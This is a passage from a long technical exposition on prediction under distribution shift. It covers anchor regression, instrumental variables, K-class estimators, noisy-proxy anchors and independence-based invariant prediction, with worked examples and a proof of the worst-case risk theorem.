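# Independence penalties for prediction under distribution shift

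## Why does an accurate predictor fail when the data change, and what does the penalty add?

An independence penalty is an extra term in the objective that a statistician minimises when fitting a predictor. The term grows when the predictor's errors depend on some recorded source of variation, such as the hospital or year each record comes from. It is meant to keep predictions accurate when that source later varies in new ways. The idea draws on instrumental variables, a technique for estimating causal effects dating from the 1920s, and on recent work in statistics and machine learning on prediction under distribution shift.

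Most prediction methods pick the function with the smallest average error on the available data. This is sensible as long as new cases come from the same process as the old ones. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) point out in *Causality-oriented robustness* that performance can deteriorate badly when the new data differ substantially. The usual accuracy figures don't measure this drop, because analysts compute them on data from the old process.

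### Risk, environments and the worst case

Let X stand for the predictors, Y for the response and f for a predictor, so that f(X) is the prediction. The residual is the prediction error, Y − f(X). The risk of f is its expected loss under a stated distribution P, here the squared loss:

R_P(f) = E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

The training distribution generates the data used to fit the predictor, and the test distribution generates the cases on which the predictor is then used. A low training risk is enough if the two distributions are the same, but if they differ, it guarantees nothing about the test risk unless the distributions are related in some way.

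Training data often already contain some variation of the relevant kind. An environment is a labelled part of the data with its own distribution. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples: records from ten countries, with the country known for each record, and economic data divided into blocks of consecutive time points. In both cases the environments of interest are mostly unseen (all the other countries, or the future economy), and the task is to predict well in them using only the few environments in the training data.

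"Predict well there" needs a definition, and the usual one is the worst-case risk. The analyst names a set of test distributions and takes the largest risk of f over that set:

sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

A robust predictor is one that makes this number small. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing 𝒫. If 𝒫 contains only the training distribution, the problem reduces to ordinary fitting, but no predictor does well if 𝒫 contains every possible distribution. A useful set is somewhere in between, and causal models are one way to describe it.

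### Causes, interventions and hidden confounders

*Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) defines a structural causal model as a list of assignments, one per variable, together with a distribution for the noise. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The function through which X enters the assignment for Y is the causal function, f⁰. When f⁰ is a straight line, its slope is the causal slope.

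An intervention changes one or more of these assignments, or the distribution of an exogenous variable (one with no causes inside the model). This produces a new distribution for everything downstream. The model assumes that all other assignments stay the same, which Jakobsen calls autonomy. He stresses that observational data cannot refute causal assumptions of this type, so a user has to defend them from knowledge of the subject. These assumptions let the user define 𝒫 concretely, as the set of all distributions that a given class of interventions would produce.

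A hidden confounder H is an unobserved variable that influences both X and Y. Family background, for instance, may affect both how long people stay in education and what they earn. Such confounding can make it impossible to determine the causal effect of X on Y from data on X and Y alone, however much there is. Jakobsen shows this with two linear models that have different causal slopes but exactly the same joint distribution of X and Y.

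An instrument Z can help separate the effect of X on Y from hidden confounding. It is an exogenous variable that affects X, is independent of the hidden confounders, and affects Y only through X. Few recorded variables clearly meet these strong requirements. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a looser notion, the anchor A, which is also exogenous and marks variation in the data, but may act directly on Y or on the hidden confounders. An experimental batch, a location or a time period can serve as an anchor even when it would not be a credible instrument.

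### Two ways of fitting a slope

Ordinary least squares finds the linear function with the lowest training risk, measured as the average squared residual. With a single predictor and all variables centred at zero, the slope is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), and the residual is uncorrelated with X. If there is a hidden confounder H, this slope generally differs from the causal one, because H affects both X and Y and the fitted slope includes the association this creates. A larger sample does not remove the difference, because it is a property of the distribution.

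Two-stage least squares uses an instrument to recover the causal slope. The analyst first regresses X on the instrument and keeps only the predicted values, which are the part of X that the instrument explains, then regresses Y on those values. Because the instrument is independent of the confounder, the predicted values are too, so the slope from the second regression approaches the causal slope as the sample grows. Equivalently, when there are as many instruments as predictors, the estimated coefficients are those that make the residual uncorrelated with the instruments. With fewer instruments than predictors, this condition no longer determines the coefficients. Jakobsen adds that the estimates are very unstable when the instrument has a weak effect on X.

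Least squares and two-stage least squares can give quite different estimates on real data. In *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022) reran David Card's 1995 analysis of schooling and earnings on 3,010 observations from the National Longitudinal Survey of Young Men. The response is the logarithm of the wage, the instrument is whether a man grew up near a four-year college, and the analysis adjusts for experience, race and geography. Least squares gives 0.072 per year of education, roughly a 7% higher wage, with a 95% interval from 0.065 to 0.079. Two-stage least squares gives 0.142, with an interval from 0.050 to 0.273. The second estimate is twice the first, but its interval contains the first, and the difference is not statistically significant. The interval is so wide because two-stage least squares uses only the variation in schooling linked to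 college proximity.

### A worked example

Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a small model in which every quantity can be worked out by hand. A takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. H and the noise terms ε_X and ε_Y are standard normal, and all four are independent. Then

X = A + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

Only X, Y and A are observed. A affects Y only through X and is independent of H, so it is a valid instrument as well as an anchor. The causal slope is 1, so intervening to raise X by one unit raises Y by one unit.

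The variance of X is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Its covariance with Y is 5, with 3 from the term X and 2 from the term 2H, since Cov(X, H) = 1. Least squares therefore gives a slope of 5/3 instead of 1. The extra 2/3 arises because H is higher on average by 1/3 of a unit for each unit of X, and H enters Y with a coefficient of 2. The slope of 5/3 describes the training data correctly, and a forecaster who expects new data to follow the same distribution should use it.

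Two-stage least squares gives a coefficient of 1. The regression of X on A has slope 1, so the first-stage prediction of X is A itself. Written in full, Y = A + 3H + ε_X + ε_Y, so the second-stage regression of Y on A also has slope 1.

Now suppose that in the test data an outside force replaces A by a fixed number t, so that X = t + H + ε_X, while the equation for Y stays as it was. A predictor with slope b then has the residual

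Y − bX = (1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y

H, ε_X and ε_Y are independent with mean zero and variance one, so the cross terms vanish on squaring and averaging. The risk is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t²(1 − b)²

The first three terms do not depend on the shift. The last term grows with the square of t for every slope except b = 1, where it is zero, so only the causal slope has a risk that does not depend on t. The table gives the risk for the two slopes above and for one halfway between them.

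| Slope b | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3 (least squares) | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 14.33 | 47.67 |
| 4/3 | 3.89 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 15.00 |
| 1 (causal) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Because A² is always 1 in training, the column for t = 1 also gives the training risk. Least squares minimizes that risk, so no slope has a smaller worst-case risk over shifts of size up to 1. The least-squares risk equals that of the causal slope at t = 2 and is almost ten times worse at t = 10. The causal slope's risk is steady but fairly high, and at t = 2 the compromise slope of 4/3 has a lower risk than both.

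The formula depends on which variable the shift acts on. If the outside force acted on H instead of X, the shift would contribute t²(3 − b)², which is zero at b = 3 rather than at the causal slope. Any guarantee of stability therefore covers only particular interventions.

### What the penalty adds

The weakness of the least-squares slope is visible in the training residuals when they are grouped by A. With slope b, the average residual is (1 − b) among cases with A = +1 and −(1 − b) among cases with A = −1. At b = 5/3 the averages are −2/3 and +2/3, so the predictor overshoots in one group and undershoots in the other. This pattern accounts for only 4/9 of a training risk of 33/9, about 12%, so minimizing training risk alone puts little weight on removing it. But the test risk multiplies t² by (1 − b)², the squared size of the pattern. A small dependence between residual and anchor in training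 therefore becomes a large error once the anchor's influence moves beyond its training range.

An independence penalty charges for the dependence directly. In general form, the analyst minimises over f

E[ℓ(Y − f(X))] + w · D(Y − f(X), A)

Here ℓ is the loss, w ≥ 0 is a weight, and D measures dependence between the residual and A, which may be an instrument, an anchor or an environment label. D is zero when the residual and A have no dependence of the kind it detects. In the worked example, with D = (1 − b)², the objective is 12 − 10b + 3b² + w(1 − b)², and the minimising slope is (5 + w)/(3 + w). The slope is again 5/3 when w = 0, falls to 4/3 when w = 3, and approaches 1 as w grows without limit.

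Methods differ mainly in their choice of D. Anchor regression penalises the part of the residual that is linear in A, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising the worst-case risk over shifts of bounded size. Saengkyongam and colleagues instead penalise any statistical dependence between the residual and A, measured with the kernel criterion HSIC. They also put the weight λ on the predictive loss rather than on the penalty, so a small λ gives strong protection.

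The objective needs both the penalty and the predictive loss. With two predictors and a single binary instrument, a line of coefficient pairs leaves the residual uncorrelated with the instrument. The penalty does not distinguish between these pairs, so the predictive loss is needed to select the most accurate one. The analyst needs A only during training, because f takes only X as input. The choice of A determines which shifts the predictor is protected against. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise encoding location if the predictor should carry over to other locations, and experimental batch if it should carry over to other batches.

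### How this differs from ridge and lasso

Statisticians have long added penalties to loss functions. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients, and the lasso adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values. These penalties are mainly useful in finite samples, where a flexible model can fit noise that will not recur, and smaller coefficients make this harder. With more data, the risk falls and the penalty can be smaller. Anchor regression addresses what Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe as another type of "overfitting", which persists even when the analyst knows the training distribution exactly. In the worked example, least squares still gives 5/3 with infinite data.

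The two kinds of penalty also move the slope towards different values. In the same example, a ridge penalty ρb² gives the slope 5/(3 + ρ), which shrinks towards zero as ρ grows. It equals the causal value at ρ = 2, but only by coincidence. If the confounding changes sign, so that Y = X − 2H + ε_Y, least squares gives 1/3, the causal slope is still 1, and any amount of ridge moves the estimate further away from it. The independence penalty moves the estimate towards 1 in both cases, because it depends on how the residual varies with A and not on the size of the coefficient.

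Ridge regression can also be interpreted as protection against independent noise added to each predictor in the test data. With such noise, the test risk equals the training risk plus the sum over predictors of the squared coefficient times the noise variance. Minimising the worst-case risk over noise up to a given variance is therefore the same as ridge regression, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues show. But measurement error in the predictors is quite different from a shift in the process that generates them.

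### Guarding against everything nearby

Distributionally robust optimisation is a well-developed alternative that needs neither anchors nor causal models. It seeks the decision with the best expected result under the worst distribution in a chosen "ambiguity set". *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the method at length. The set often contains every distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution, usually that of the training data. One option is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The user chooses the maximum distance, called the radius, and at radius zero the set contains only the reference distribution.

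Such a ball has no preferred direction. Shen and colleagues argue that if the real shifts run mostly one way, a ball wide enough to reach them also includes many distributions that will never occur, and the resulting predictor can be overly cautious, especially with many predictors. In the worked example, starting from t = 0, shifting X by t also shifts Y by t, so the whole cloud of points moves a Wasserstein distance of √2·|t|. A ball with that radius also contains the cloud in which X has gone up by t and Y has gone down by t. No shift of X alone can produce that cloud, yet it adds t²(1 + b)² to the risk of slope b. For a slope of 1, whose risk is unaffected by the shifts that do happen, the increase is 4t².

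Causal prediction is the opposite extreme. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) describes it as achieving "infinite" robustness, because it is worst-case optimal under interventions on the predictors of any direction and any strength. An independence penalty with a finite weight protects only up to some strength, and only in directions along which the recorded anchor has already moved the data. Its protection therefore depends on what varied in training. A distance ball gives some protection against a small shift of any kind, but the penalty adds none if no recorded anchor has ever moved the data in the direction of the shift.

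## How does penalising correlation with an anchor guard against shifts?

Anchor regression is the simplest independence penalty. It uses a linear predictor and squared-error loss, and penalises only the linear dependence between the residual and the anchor. Because of these restrictions, the penalised training loss equals the worst-case risk over a known set of shifts for every choice of coefficients.

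### The objective

Let the predictor be f(X) = Xᵀb, with coefficient vector b, and let R = Y − Xᵀb be its residual. All variables have mean zero. Regress R linearly on the anchor A and call the fitted values P_A R. They are the part of the residual that A explains linearly. The remainder, R − P_A R, is uncorrelated with them, so the training risk splits into two terms:

E[R²] = E[(R − P_A R)²] + E[(P_A R)²]

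Rothenhäusler and colleagues put a weight γ ≥ 0 on the second term and minimise over b

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ · E[(P_A R)²]

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary training risk, and the solution is least squares. The penalty on dependence therefore has weight γ − 1, which corresponds to w in the general form given earlier.

At γ = 0, the part of the residual that A explains does not add to the loss. The solution is the coefficient of X in a least-squares regression of Y on both X and A. Statisticians call this partialling out A, or adjusting for it, and it is a common way to remove differences between batches or subpopulations.

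As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches two-stage least squares with A as the instrument. The anchor part of the residual goes to zero if any coefficient vector can make it zero, and if several can, the limit is the one with the lowest training risk. Making the residual uncorrelated with q anchors means solving q equations with one unknown per predictor. This is always possible if there are no more anchors than predictors and the covariance matrix between the two has full rank. With more anchors than predictors, the equations may have no solution, and the penalised loss then grows without bound as γ increases. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call solvability the projectability condition and note that an analyst can test it on data.

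### Environments and computation

When the anchor is an environment label, the analyst encodes it as a set of 0/1 indicator variables. The best linear fit of the residual on these indicators is its mean in each environment. The objective is then an average over environments e of

Var_e(R) + γ · (mean_e R)²

If a predictor is consistently too high in one hospital and too low in another, the loss multiplies the square of these average errors by γ, while scatter around each hospital's mean error has a weight of one. If the environments (here, hospitals) differ greatly in size, a few large ones can dominate the penalty. In that case, Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise giving each environment equal weight.

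The computation needs only a least-squares routine. Let Π_A be the matrix that projects a column of data onto the anchor columns. The analyst forms

X̃ = (Id − Π_A)X + √γ · Π_A X

Ỹ = (Id − Π_A)Y + √γ · Π_A Y

and regresses Ỹ on X̃. With environment labels, this means splitting each record into its environment's mean and its deviation from that mean, then multiplying the mean by √γ. At γ = 5 the environments end up about 2.24 times as far apart as they really are, and the scatter within each one is unchanged. The transformed data imitate a more heterogeneous training set.

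When there are more predictors than observations, the analyst can add a lasso penalty and run ordinary lasso software on the transformed data. But the standard errors and p-values from this software are not valid, because the usual distribution theory for the estimates can fail under hidden confounding.

### The path of slopes in the worked example

In the earlier example, with X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y, a penalty of weight w gave the slope (5 + w)/(3 + w). Substituting w = γ − 1 gives

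b(γ) = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ) = 1 + 2/(2 + γ)

| γ | Method | Slope b(γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Partialling out A | 2 |
| 1 | Least squares | 5/3 |
| 5 | Anchor regression | 9/7 |
| ∞ | Two-stage least squares | 1 |

Partialling out A gives the slope furthest from the causal value of 1. It removes the only variation in X that comes from neither the confounder H nor noise in X. Half of the remaining variation comes from H, so adjusting for A, which analysts often do as a precaution, raises the bias here from 2/3 to 1.

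### The worst-case theorem

The theorem assumes a linear structural causal model. Stack the predictors, the response and the hidden variables into one vector. In training, it satisfies

(X, Y, H) = B · (X, Y, H) + ε + MA

The matrix B holds the effects of these variables on one another, and the shift matrix M holds the direct effects of the anchor on each of them. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of A. The matrix Id − B must be invertible, so that the equations have exactly one solution. In the test data, a shift v replaces the anchor's contribution MA:

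(X, Y, H) = B · (X, Y, H) + ε + v

B and the distribution of ε stay the same. The theorem covers the set C^γ of all shifts v that satisfy

vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left side is positive semidefinite. Equivalently, the square of any weighted sum of the components of v is at most γ times the average square of the same weighted sum of the components of MA in training. The permitted shifts fill an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data most, and has no width in directions in which the anchor never moved the data.

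Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every b,

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ · E[(P_A R)²] = sup over v in C^γ of E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²]

The left side involves only the training distribution, and the right side is a worst-case risk over unobserved distributions. The two sides are equal for every b, so the same b minimises both.

**The residual is linear in noise and shift.** Solving the training equations gives (X, Y, H) = (Id − B)⁻¹(ε + MA). The residual is a weighted sum of X and Y, so it has the form

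R = cᵀε + cᵀMA

where the vector c depends on b and B but not on the anchor. In the test data, the residual is cᵀε + cᵀv, with the same c.

The two terms of the objective correspond to noise and anchor. Because ε has mean zero given A, the linear regression of R on A gives P_A R = cᵀMA, and the remainder is cᵀε.

**The cross term vanishes.** Squaring the test residual and averaging gives

E_v[R²] = E[(cᵀε)²] + 2 E[cᵀε · cᵀv] + E[(cᵀv)²]

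The middle term is zero because ε has mean zero and is independent of v. The first term equals E[(R − P_A R)²], which the analyst can estimate from training data. Only the last term involves the shift.

**The largest shift term equals the penalty.** Write S = M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ. By the definition of C^γ, every permitted fixed shift satisfies

(cᵀv)² ≤ γ · cᵀSc = γ · E[(cᵀMA)²] = γ · E[(P_A R)²]

The permitted shift v = √γ · Sc / √(cᵀSc) reaches this bound. Substituting it gives (cᵀv)² = γ · cᵀSc, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms that v lies in C^γ. If cᵀSc = 0, both the penalty and the shift term are zero, which completes the proof.

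The analyst never has to estimate B or M, because they enter only through the residual's dependence on A, which can be measured from the data. The variables need not be normally distributed, but the noise must have the same variances and covariances in the test data as in training, since otherwise the first term would change.

*Distributional anchor regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2022) gives the version for random shifts, v = Mδ, where δ is independent of the noise and satisfies E[δδᵀ] ⪯ γ E[AAᵀ]. In one worst case, δ is the training anchor multiplied by √γ. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) similarly interprets γ as a multiple of the heterogeneity already observed. Because γ multiplies squared size, protecting against shifts three times as large as those in training requires γ = 9. A finite γ makes sense when the analyst has some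 idea of how strong future interventions will be, since robustness to arbitrarily strong ones may then be needlessly conservative, as *Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation* (2024) also argues.

### Checking the theorem by hand

In the worked example the anchor acts only on X, with coefficient 1, and E[A²] = 1. C^γ is therefore the set of shifts of X by an amount t with t² ≤ γ. At γ = 5 the slope is 9/7, and the two parts of the training objective are

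E[(R − P_A R)²] = (3 − 9/7)² + (1 − 9/7)² + 1 = 197/49

γ · E[(P_A R)²] = 5 · (1 − 9/7)² = 20/49

Their sum is 217/49, or about 4.43. After a shift of t, the same slope has a test risk of 197/49 + 4t²/49. This risk is largest at the edge of the permitted set, where t² = 5 and it also equals 217/49.

No slope has a smaller worst-case risk over these shifts than the anchor solution. The worst-case risk is 5.44 for least squares and 5 for the causal slope. Under larger shifts, the anchor solution's risk continues to rise slowly, and the causal slope eventually has lower risk. When there is no shift, partialling out is optimal.

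A compromise can help even when the shift is not exactly at the edge of the range it protects against. Rothenhäusler and colleagues test the full range of γ on data in which X has moved by 1.8. The risk is 4.29 for anchor regression with γ = 5, compared with 4.66 for least squares, 5 for the causal slope and 6.24 for partialling out. A later section covers how much this protection raises the risk when nothing shifts, and how to choose γ.

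### When the anchor also acts on the response or the confounder

The proof holds even if A acts on Y and H as well as X, so the rows of M for all three may be nonzero. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give the example of gene activity measured in several experimental batches. The batch may affect the predictor gene, the response gene, or an unobserved third gene that regulates both. The batch label is an instrument only if the batch affects the predictor gene alone. Anchor regression allows all three cases, and the user doesn't have to know which one holds.

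The worst-case guarantee still holds for shifts that move the same variables in the same proportions as the anchor did in training, but the causal interpretation fails. Suppose the worked example had Y = X + 2H − A + ε_Y, so that the anchor also lowers Y directly. Raising A by one unit still raises X by one unit but leaves Y unchanged, because the two effects cancel. The slope is now b(γ) = 4/(2 + γ), which tends to zero as γ grows. Zero is the wrong estimate of the effect of X on Y, since the causal slope is still 1, but it is well suited to prediction under large shifts of this type, which change X without changing Y. The zero slope has a risk of 11 for any size of shift t, while the causal slope has a risk of 5 + t².

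Rothenhäusler and colleagues train on a model in which the causal slope is known to be 1, then shift the hidden confounder H by varying amounts. Predictions from the causal slope are worse than those from partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 for every size of shift. Partialling out and least squares are slightly better than anchor regression for small shifts, and anchor regression is best for medium and large ones.

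A variant of the worked example shows the same pattern. Let the anchor act on the confounder, so that H = A + ε_H, X = H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y. An intervention that sets A to t adds t²(3 − b)² to the risk, as the earlier shift in H did. The causal slope then has a risk of 5 + 4t², which is worse than the 3 + t² from partialling out, even at t = 0. Anchor regression now gives the slope b(γ) = 3 − 2/(2 + γ). As γ grows, this slope moves away from the causal slope and towards 3, where the shift adds nothing to the risk. At γ = 5 the slope is 19/7 and the risk is 197/49 + 4t²/49, the same as before.

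Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that repeating the whole procedure on a new population gives the same coefficients in the limit γ → ∞, even if the shifts there have quite different sizes. The new shifts must still run in the directions of M, the new noise covariance must be a multiple of the old one, and the projectability condition must hold. A solution with finite γ need not replicate, because it depends on how much the anchor varied in training. In the original example, for instance, the slope would be 1 + 2/(2 + 4γ) if A took the values ±2.

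### When γ makes no difference

Sometimes all values of γ give the same coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this anchor stability and show that comparing the coefficients at γ = 0 and as γ → ∞ is enough to check for it. If the two sets of coefficients agree and the projectability condition holds, the residual of the shared solution is uncorrelated with the anchor, so the solution's risk is the same under shifts of any strength in the directions of M.

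Anchor stability also supports a causal reading if the graph of effects has no cycles, some anchor acts directly on each predictor, and every zero partial correlation reflects a missing connection in the graph rather than an accidental cancellation. The coefficients then equal the total causal effects of the predictors, and no hidden variable confounds the predictors with the response. This could help an analyst screen many candidate effects when unsure whether A is an instrument, a confounder or neither.

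The assumption about cancellations matters. If the anchor also raises Y directly by one unit in the worked example, so that Y = X + 2H + A + ε_Y, then every γ gives a slope of 2, even though the causal slope is 1 and H still confounds the relationship. This happens because the anchor's direct effect creates the same slope as the confounding does. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation is hard to distinguish from agreement in a finite sample. In the schooling data discussed earlier, a twofold difference between the least squares and two-stage least squares estimates was not statistically significant, so failing to find a difference can be weak evidence of stability.

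### A quantile interpretation

Anchor regression also has an interpretation that needs no causal model. Suppose X, Y and A are jointly normal. For a given value of A, the expected squared residual is

E[R² | A] = E[(R − P_A R)²] + (P_A R)²

The first term is the same for all values of A. The second varies with A, and because P_A R is normal with mean zero, it equals E[(P_A R)²] times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that the α-quantile of E[R² | A] equals the anchor objective, with γ set to the α-quantile of that distribution.

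Choosing γ = 3.84 therefore minimises the 95% quantile of the expected error across anchor values. With many hospitals, this is the error that only one hospital in twenty exceeds. Least squares, with γ = 1, corresponds to roughly the 68% quantile, and γ = 5 to about the 97.5% quantile. A similar result holds for discrete anchors if every level receives equal weight.

This gives a natural scale for γ, but the quantiles refer to anchor values drawn from the training distribution, which is a different population from the theorem's. Only the structural model justifies claims about anchor values more extreme than those seen in training.

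### The K-class estimators of econometrics

Econometricians had been using the same family of estimators since the 1950s. Henri Theil and A. L. Nagar introduced K-class estimators to improve on two-stage least squares, which can behave badly in small samples. With the anchors as instruments, and for a parameter κ below 1, a K-class estimator minimises the sample version of

(1 − κ) · E[R²] + κ · E[(P_A R)²]

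Dividing by 1 − κ and splitting E[R²] into its two parts gives the anchor objective with

γ = 1/(1 − κ)

So κ = 0 gives least squares, κ = 0.8 gives anchor regression with γ = 5, and κ → 1 gives two-stage least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Jakobsen with noticing the identity. Some K-class estimators have no anchor counterpart. Limited-information maximum likelihood, for example, sets κ to 1 or slightly above, which no finite positive γ can match.

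Econometricians use K-class estimators to estimate the causal coefficient, so they treat the distance between the estimate and that coefficient as bias, worth accepting only if it reduces the variance. For prediction under bounded shifts, that distance is desirable in itself, even with unlimited data. The identity means that an estimate with κ fixed below 1 has a worst-case prediction guarantee, even when the instruments are invalid.

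### Anchors measured with noise

The relevant anchor may be missing from the data. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst et al., 2021) gives a medical example in which an anchor A, such as smoking or socioeconomic status, affects both a patient's current health X and a later outcome Y. These factors vary between places and over time, and may not be recorded. If A acts on X with coefficient β_X and directly on Y with coefficient β_Y, and X acts on Y with coefficient α, the best slope for predicting Y from X depends on how much A varies in the test population. With no other confounding, the slope is α when A is constant and approaches α + β_Y/β_X as the variance of A grows.

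Often the analyst has a proxy instead, such as a questionnaire answer about smoking. Let W = A + U, where the measurement error U is independent of everything else. Using W in place of A weakens the penalty. In the original worked example, the part of the residual that W explains has mean square ρ(1 − b)², where

ρ = Var(A) / Var(W)

This is the reliability ratio, the share of the proxy's variance that reflects the true anchor. The extra charge γ − 1 shrinks by the same factor, so the analyst in fact obtains the protection of

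γ_eff = 1 + ρ(γ − 1)

With ρ = 1/2 and γ = 5, the effective γ is 3, so the slope is 7/5 instead of 9/7, and the guarantee covers shifts up to 1.73 instead of 2.24. Oberst and colleagues prove that, in general, anchor regression with a noisy proxy still minimises a worst-case risk, but over a smaller set of shifts. An analyst who knew ρ could compensate with a larger γ, but ρ can't be determined from a single proxy. With several anchors, some proxies may be more reliable than others, so the noise can also change the shape of the set, and no single γ corrects for that.

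A second proxy solves the problem if its measurement error is independent of the first one's. Let W₁ = A + U₁ and W₂ = A + U₂. Measurement error inflates the variance of each proxy but does not affect the covariance between them, which equals Var(A). It leaves the covariance of each proxy with the residual unchanged too. The quantity

Cov(R, W₁) · Cov(R, W₂) / Cov(W₁, W₂)

therefore equals the original penalty E[(P_A R)²], here (1 − b)². Oberst and colleagues show that two suitable proxies restore the guarantee that the true anchor would have given. Two questions on the same form would probably not qualify, since a patient who understates smoking in one answer is likely to do so in the other.

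### Ordered and censored responses

The difference Y − f(X) has no clear meaning when Y is a grade such as mild, moderate or severe. It can't be computed for a patient who is still alive when a study ends, because only a lower bound on the survival time is known. Kook and colleagues extend anchor regression to such responses by replacing both the squared error and the residual.

They start from a transformation model, which describes the whole conditional distribution of Y and not only its mean:

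P(Y ≤ y | X = x) = F(h(y | x))

F is a fixed distribution function, such as the normal or the logistic, and h, which is fitted to the data, is a function that never decreases in y. Kook and colleagues replace the squared error with this model's negative log-likelihood, and the residual with the score residual. The score residual is the derivative of an observation's log-likelihood with respect to a constant added to the model, and it measures how strongly that observation pulls the predicted distribution up or down. The penalty term penalises correlation between the score residuals and the anchors.

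For the logistic distribution, the score residual has a simple form. If an observation is known only to lie in an interval, the residual is, up to a choice of sign,

F_upper + F_lower − 1

where F_upper and F_lower are the predicted probabilities of falling below the interval's upper and lower ends. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to mild, moderate and severe disease. The residual is −0.5 for a patient with mild disease, 0.3 for moderate and 0.8 for severe, and these average to zero under the model's own probabilities. A patient who survives beyond the end of a study has F_upper = 1, so the residual is the predicted probability of dying earlier.

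As the penalty grows, the method moves from ordinary maximum likelihood to a solution whose score residuals are uncorrelated with the anchors. Kook and colleagues prove results on the invariance of these residuals and on recovering the causal parameter when the anchor is a valid instrument. The worst-case proof above doesn't carry over directly, because it squares a residual that is linear in the shift, and a log-likelihood generally lacks this form.

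### What linearity and mean shifts leave out

Extrapolating from training shifts of size 1 to shifts of size √5 relies on the model being linear. If the effect of X on Y levels off just beyond the training range, the training data look the same, but the penalised loss is no longer the worst-case risk. Bühlmann has extended the method to nonlinear predictors with anchor boosting, but fitting a more flexible predictor gives no information about regions without data. The penalty also detects only linear dependence on A. With a continuous anchor, such as calendar time, a residual that is too high at both ends of the period and too low in the middle can have zero correlation with A. Dividing the period into blocks and using the block as an environment label would expose this pattern.

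Environment labels don't help when the environments differ in variance but not in mean. Suppose the hidden confounder H has a standard deviation of 1 in one environment and 2 in another of equal size, with X = H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y in both. The mean residual is zero in each environment for every slope, so the penalty is always zero and anchor regression returns the least-squares slope of 17/7 for every γ ≥ 0.

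But the variance of the residuals differs between the environments, at 3.37 in one and 4.35 in the other, which is a warning sign. If the standard deviation of H rises to 10 in the test data, this slope has a risk of 35.7, compared with 5 for a slope of 3. DRIG, a method by Shen and colleagues covered in a later section, uses such differences in variance as well as differences in mean.

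## What does full independence detect that zero correlation misses?

Two variables can have zero correlation and still be strongly dependent. A penalty on any statistical dependence therefore detects cases that anchor regression misses, such as a residual whose spread varies with the anchor while its mean does not. This penalty also requires a stronger assumption about the errors in Y.

### Two restrictions on the residual

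Saengkyongam and colleagues study the instrument setting with the model

X = g(Z, H, ε_X)

Y = f⁰(X) + h(H, ε_Y)

The instrument Z, the hidden confounder H and the noise terms are independent of one another, and h(H, ε_Y) has mean zero. The function g can take any form, but H and ε_Y must enter Y through the additive term h(H, ε_Y). Subtracting the causal function from Y then leaves only this term, which is independent of Z.

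Most instrumental-variable methods use only part of this information. They look for a function f that satisfies the moment restriction

E[η(Z)(Y − f(X))] = 0

for one or more functions η that the analyst chooses. With η(Z) = Z this is the zero-correlation condition behind two-stage least squares. If the restriction holds for every η, the mean residual is zero at every value of Z, a property that econometricians call mean independence.

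The independence restriction asks for more:

Z ⊥ Y − f(X)

The symbol ⊥ means statistical independence. If R is the residual, independence of Z and R is equivalent to E[η(Z)ψ(R)] = E[η(Z)]·E[ψ(R)] for all bounded continuous functions η and ψ. The moment restriction requires the same factorization only for ψ(r) = r, so it compares only means. Adding ψ(r) = r² compares variances, and other choices of ψ compare skewness, tails or any other feature of the distribution. A function f that meets the independence restriction is an invariant predictor.

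An estimator of f⁰ needs a restriction that only f⁰ satisfies. Suppose f(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ, with p known basis functions φ and true coefficients θ⁰, and let τ = θ⁰ − θ be the difference between the true coefficients and those of a rival. The moment restriction identifies θ⁰ if

E[η(Z)φ(X)ᵀ]τ = 0 only when τ = 0

which means that the matrix of expectations has rank p. The independence restriction identifies θ⁰ if

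Z ⊥ h(H, ε_Y) + φ(X)ᵀτ only when τ = 0

The expression to the right of the ⊥ sign is the rival's residual. An analyst can check the rank condition on data because it involves only X and Z, but the second condition involves the unobserved error. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the independence restriction identifies θ⁰ whenever the moment restriction does, and also in some cases where the moment restriction does not.

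Analysts usually justify an instrument Z by arguing that it affects Y only through X and shares no causes with Y. In a structural model with additive errors, these conditions imply that Z is independent of the error in Y, not just uncorrelated with it. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Independent, Discrete Instruments* (Loh, 2019) starts from the observation that econometricians tend to justify the assumption about means by claiming independence.

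### An instrument that changes only the variance

One of the simulation models of Saengkyongam and colleagues shows the difference clearly. Let Z, H, ε_X and ε_Y be independent standard normal variables, and let

X = Z·ε_X + H

Y = −2X − 4H + ε_Y

The causal slope is −2. The mean of X is zero at every value of Z, but its variance is Z² + 1, so the instrument changes only the spread of X.

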